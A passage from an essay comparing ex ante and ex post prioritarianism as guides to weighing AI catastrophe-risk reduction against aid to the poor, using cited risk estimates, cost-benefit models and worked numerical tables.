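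If most people are not averse to catastrophe, that is evidence against the catastrophe-averse rule as a description of public opinion, but it can't help us choose between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, since neither is averse to catastrophe. The findings also may not apply to an AI catastrophe. Even a very large industrial accident leaves nearly everyone alive, so a person who gives its victims no extra weight could still give extra weight to the victims of an event that kills most of humanity.

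## AI risk compared with helping the poor today

To apply the formulas to AI, we need to know the chance of a catastrophe, how much spending on prevention would lower that chance, and how much good the same money could do for people in poverty. In 2026, researchers offered many estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They have said far less about how far a given amount of spending would lower it, although that matters more.

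### Estimates of the risk

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and objects that no data support such numbers. Scribner (2026) collected several other estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10 to 20 percent but added that anyone giving such figures "is really just making a wild guess". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

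The table adds estimates by Neel Nanda, from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*; by Turner, from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*; and by Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The survey figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The last column compares each estimate with the crossing point of about 56 percent, above which the ex ante version values a small cut in risk more highly than the ex post version does. This crossing point assumes the square-root function and wellbeing levels of 100 without a catastrophe and 36 with one.

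| Source and date | Estimate | What it covers | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Below |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | All humans killed within ten years | Below, unless far above 10% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | Below, unless far above 10% |
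| Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not defined further | Below |
| Turner, October 2026 | One in three | Humanity killed within ten years | Below |
| Irving, cited October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction, no time limit given | Just below |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Above |
| Roman Yampolskiy, cited September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined further | Above |

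Most of these people should therefore expect each percentage point of risk to count for more under the ex post version. Williams's figure is conditional, so even Williams may put the overall risk below the crossing point.

Not all the estimates measure the p in the formulas. Some cover ten years rather than a lifetime, and some include disempowerment, which might leave people alive at a level well above 36. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the researchers' survey question, but their answers are hardly independent evidence, because such models learn from what people have written.

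### How much risk money can remove

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, which include 10 percent for AI, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17 percent or more over the next hundred years, or about 1.85 percent per decade.

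In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures that include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that period by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 7 percent a year, that sum is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

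Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, and that the benefits would then be more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio is over 20. They also calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive.

The weak point of the argument is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but gives little reason to believe the measures would achieve it. We also can't infer much about AI from this estimate, because they allot at most $10 billion of the total spending to AI safety and governance.

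A prioritarian would also count lives outside the United States. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, which lowers the cost per life from $2.2 million to $80,000. If the people who pay are all alike and are also the people protected, ex ante weights again cancel out. Ex post weights strengthen the case for spending. In Adler's simulation, they raised the acceptable cost of protecting everyone equally by 30 percent with a priority parameter of 1 and by 88 percent with a parameter of 2. Similar increases would raise the $646 billion to roughly $840 billion and $1.2 trillion, respectively.

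Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. In his model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk at the end of a ten-year period. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values her remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 times her annual consumption. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

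Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these results.

The model has only one representative person, so a priority function has no rich and poor to distinguish, and ex ante prioritarianism gives the same answer as utilitarianism. Ex post prioritarianism makes survival more valuable relative to consumption. If her wellbeing is 100 if she survives and 36 if she dies, and the risk of death is 1 percent, the relative value of survival rises by about 24 percent with a square root priority function and 57 percent with a logarithmic one. For comparison, Jones finds that a 50 percent increase in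 the value of life raises optimal spending on reducing the risk from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP.

Jones is far less optimistic than Shulman and Thornley about what money can achieve. US GDP is about $28 trillion, so in his main case the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. That is a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure and a hundredth of their preferred one. Their proposed spending also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which may explain part of the difference, but both sides assumed the effect of spending rather than measuring it.

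### A comparison for the whole world

Suppose a world government can spend $400 billion on either AI safety or helping the poor. Suppose also that there are 8 billion people in three groups, and that each person faces a 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. The shares and levels below are invented, and g is the square root function.

| | Share of people | Level without a catastrophe | Level with one | Utilitarian value per unit of risk | Ex post | Ex ante |
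|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 30% | 100 | 36 | 64 | 4 | 3.31 |
| Middle | 60% | 64 | 25 | 39 | 3 | 2.52 |
| Poor | 10% | 25 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Average | | | | 44.2 | 3.2 | 2.67 |

Suppose that helping the poor now, for example with better food or medicine, adds to a poor person's lifetime well-being whether or not a catastrophe follows. One unit of such help is worth 1 to a utilitarian. An ex post prioritarian values it at 0.1 if the person's lifetime well-being would be 25 and at 0.167 if it would be 9, for an expected value of 0.107. An ex ante prioritarian values it at 0.103, the slope of g at her expected well-being of 23.4. Reducing risk by one unit, averaged over the world's population, is therefore worth 44.2 units of help to the utilitarian, 30 to the ex post prioritarian and 25.8 to the ex ante prioritarian.

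If spending $400 billion lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents 8 million deaths in expectation, at $50,000 each. Based on this figure, the next table gives the highest cost per unit of well-being at which helping the poor does more good. On the crude scale used earlier, one unit is about one good year of life.

| Reduction in risk for $400 billion | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
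|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $230 | $330 | $390 |
| 0.1 points | $1,130 | $1,670 | $1,940 |
| 0.01 points | $11,300 | $16,700 | $19,400 |
| 0.005 points | $22,600 | $33,300 | $38,800 |

If help costs $1,800 per unit and the reduction is 0.1 points, the utilitarian and the ex post prioritarian would fund AI safety, while the ex ante prioritarian would help the poor. Such disagreements arise only within a narrow range of prices. Switching from the ex post to the ex ante version raises the break-even price by 16 percent, while going from the largest reduction in the table to the smallest raises it a hundredfold. Anyone unsure whether the money would buy a reduction of 0.5 points or 0.005 therefore has little to gain from choosing between the two versions first.

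The strength of priority for the worse off also matters more than the choice between the ex ante and ex post versions, as the next table shows for the same 10 percent risk. Its middle columns give the value of one unit of risk in units of help for the poor.

| Priority parameter | Ex post | Ex ante | Share of ex post value from protecting the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 26 | 6% |
| 1 | 21 | 16 | 11% |
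| 2 | 10 | 6.3 | 26% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 51% |

The poor would die in the catastrophe too, and at a lower level of wellbeing than anyone else, although critics sometimes describe AI safety as a concern of comfortable people. With a priority parameter of 3, protecting the poorest tenth accounts for about half of the safety measure's value under both the ex ante and ex post versions. This narrows the gap between the versions. The ex post value is about 1.6 times the ex ante value here, compared with more than four times, with the same parameter, in the earlier example where the measure protected only people who would otherwise reach 100.

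With the square root, the ex ante value stays close to 26 units of help whether the starting risk is 1, 10 or 50 percent, because a higher risk worsens the prospects of rich and poor alike. The ex post value falls from about 32 units at a risk of 1 percent to 24 at 50 percent, because a higher risk makes the poor more likely to end up at 9, where help matters most. The two values cross at a risk of about 37 percent rather than 56. Turner's estimate is still below that point, but Irving's is above it. If the help would benefit the poor only after the time when a catastrophe would have happened, as schooling might, the values don't cross at all.

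### When helping the poor means saving lives

Much of the best help for poor people prevents early deaths, so each recipient's benefit is uncertain too. Suppose a poor child has a 2 percent risk of dying of malaria, which would leave her with a wellbeing level of 1. Otherwise, she has the same prospects as the other poor people in the example, a 90 percent chance of 25 and a 10 percent chance of 9. A programme can lower the malaria risk slightly for many such children.

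Preventing one of these deaths is worth 22.4 units on the utilitarian scale, 3.8 on the ex post prioritarian scale and about 2.34 on the ex ante prioritarian scale. If spending $400 billion lowers AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, a utilitarian would prefer to fund the malaria programme only if it can save a child for less than about $25,000. An ex ante prioritarian would prefer the malaria programme at up to $44,000 per child saved, and an ex post prioritarian at up to $59,000.

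The ex post version now favours the poor most. It gives great weight to keeping a child from ending up at 1, while the ex ante version gives that child less weight because the child's expected level is about 23. Ex post prioritarianism gives extra weight to preventing any rare but terrible outcome, including death from malaria, so it is not simply the version that favours AI safety. The figures depend heavily on how we score the lives of people who die very young, which was already a difficulty for the ex post formula.

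### Poor people and the benefits of AI

AI could also speed up economic growth, and in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of one in three. If well-being levels off faster and cannot rise above a fixed limit, the acceptable total risk drops to about 4 percent.

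The parameter that Jones varies describes how quickly extra consumption stops improving a person's life. We can add a separate priority parameter, which applies to well-being itself. In Jones's logarithmic case, with no discounting and everyone halfway through an 80-year life, an ex ante prioritarian accepts the same one-in-three risk as a utilitarian, because everyone's prospects are alike. An ex post prioritarian accepts a risk of about 20 percent if she values the square root of well-being, and about 9 percent if she values its logarithm. With a priority parameter of 2, she wouldn't run the AI at all. The two versions disagree in this choice because the benefit and the danger are both large and everyone shares them.

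Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble for a higher standard of living. In his logarithmic example, if the risk of extinction were 2 percent a year, the average American should refuse to run the AI. But someone with a tenth of the average American's consumption should accept a total risk of 23 percent, provided that growth reaches her as quickly as everyone else. Giving priority to the poor can therefore be a reason to develop AI faster, although ex post prioritarians would also be more cautious on the poor person's behalf.

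Better medicine would strengthen this reason. Jones found that halving mortality would raise the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more, according to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford. A prioritarian would want to know whether the poor would get the new treatments, since she would give the most weight to extra years for people who would otherwise die young.

### Whose evidence counts

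Ex ante prioritarians need to know each person's prospects, but Hubinger and LeCun would describe the same person's prospects very differently. The formulas use the decision-maker's probabilities. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that no established field has a track record of predicting extinctions caused by AI, so a researcher's job title doesn't make their probability of extinction an expert estimate. A government still has to act on some probability, even if no forecaster has earned much trust.

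Using the government's probability weakens the best argument for ex ante prioritarianism, which is that we can justify a policy to each person by pointing to her own prospects. Suppose officials put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and cancel a safety measure because the money would improve people's prospects more if spent elsewhere. Somebody who puts the risk at 50 percent won't accept that her prospects have improved.

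Using each person's own probabilities would be worse. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 64 for certain, or one of them can have 100 and the other 9. Each is 90 percent sure of being the one who gets 100, and so expects 90.9. An ex ante prioritarian who relies on their beliefs should therefore choose the gamble. But the two levels add up to 109, so on any single set of probabilities at least one of them must expect less than 64. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A dangerous example would be people agreeing to race towards advanced AI because each expects to win.

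Ex ante prioritarians do more for identified victims than for statistical ones, so better evidence about who will die can also change which policy they fund. In the malaria example, their limit rises from $44,000 to $72,000 per child if doctors know which child will die without help, while the ex post limit stays at $59,000. An ex ante prioritarian might therefore move money from AI safety to malaria because a new blood test showed which children would die without help, even if the malaria programme saved the same number of children.

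One possible solution is Steuwer's proposal to discount people's claims only for objective risk. But whether a particular way of building AI is safe may already be settled, even though nobody knows the answer. If so, a rich person's real prospect is either 100 or 36. An ex ante prioritarian who gives 36 a 10 percent chance would then score each possible prospect and take the weighted average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6, which is the ex post formula. The proposal would therefore remove the difference between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism in the case of AI risk, where we wanted to apply it.

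### People who may never exist

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Adler extends the ex post rule to them. If ρᵢ(b) is the probability that person i will exist and have life b, the score is

Σᵢ Σ_b ρᵢ(b) · [ g(w(b)) − g(w*) ]

In the total version of the rule, w* is the level of a life that is exactly as good for a person as never existing. In the critical-level version, it is the level a life must exceed for its existence to make the outcome better. Adler doesn't choose between them, but he thinks we should subtract the same amount for each person, because then we can still ignore the dead and anyone else a policy doesn't affect. We couldn't do this if we ranked outcomes by average well-being, for example.

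Suppose every future person would have a life at 64. With the square root and w* at zero, each of them adds 8 to the value of a unit of risk, compared with an average of 3.2 for people alive today. If ten future people would follow each living person, they add 80, and almost nothing else in the comparison matters. Each adds only 3 if w* is 25, and subtracts 1 if w* is 81, so on this rule their existence would then make the outcome worse. Once we count future people, the choice of w* can matter more than anything else discussed so far except the number of future people.

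It is hard even to describe these people's prospects under the ex ante version. If we count only the outcomes in which a person exists, she has a level of 64 with or without the safety measure, so preventing extinction does nothing for her. If we instead count never existing as a level of zero, the total depends on how many possible children we count. Suppose that exactly one of four possible children will be born, with equal chances, and will live at 64. Each has an expected level of 16, and the square roots of those levels add up to 16. With a million possible children, each has an expected level of 0.000064, and the square roots add up to 8,000. The ex post rule gives a score of 8 in both cases, because one child lives at 64.

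Which child is born depends on which sperm reaches which egg, so the number of possible children is enormous. The value of one more life should not depend on how many other people might have been born instead. An ex ante prioritarian could apply the ex post rule to possible people and the ex ante formula to everyone else, but she would then need to explain why the argument for considering prospects applies only to people who already exist.

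### If we can't add up people's claims

Both kinds of prioritarian let small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to one. Contractualists often refuse to do this. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. In his best-known example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we must help him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

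Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this idea to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. On the ex ante reading of contractualism, a person's claim depends on how much our help would improve her expected well-being. In one case, Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all the others. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, compared with half a life for helping Amy, but Amy probably has the stronger claim.

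By this reasoning, Rethink Priorities usually favours bednets over reducing the risk of extinction. Efforts against extinction might lower each person's risk by only one chance in 10,000, and any particular possible person is so unlikely to be born that her claim is minute. But according to the article, work on AI could take priority if the risk and the reduction are large enough. Suppose a bednet lowers the malaria risk of the child in the earlier example from 2 to 1 percent, which raises her expected level by about 0.22. Lowering AI risk by 0.1 percentage points raises a rich person's expected level by only 0.064, so the child has the stronger claim. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, the rich person's claim is stronger, because his expected level rises by 0.32.

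A charity donor could never change AI risk by that much, so on this view she should buy the bednets. A government with $400 billion might be able to, so the same principle could lead it to the opposite conclusion. Rethink Priorities also allows contractualists to consider how many people are on each side when their claims are close in strength. Then the billions of people at risk from AI could outweigh the children even if the reduction were smaller than 0.5 points.

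Judging by the complaints people would have once the outcome is known (an ex post reading), the philosopher Emma Curran concludes that we should not prioritise extinction risk. A large malaria programme is almost certain to save some child who would otherwise lose most of her life, whereas a measure that lowers AI risk by 0.1 percentage points has a 99.9 percent chance of saving nobody. But if the measure does prevent a catastrophe, it saves billions of people, many of whom would otherwise lose more than the child, so the ex post verdict depends on how heavily we discount complaints that will probably never arise.
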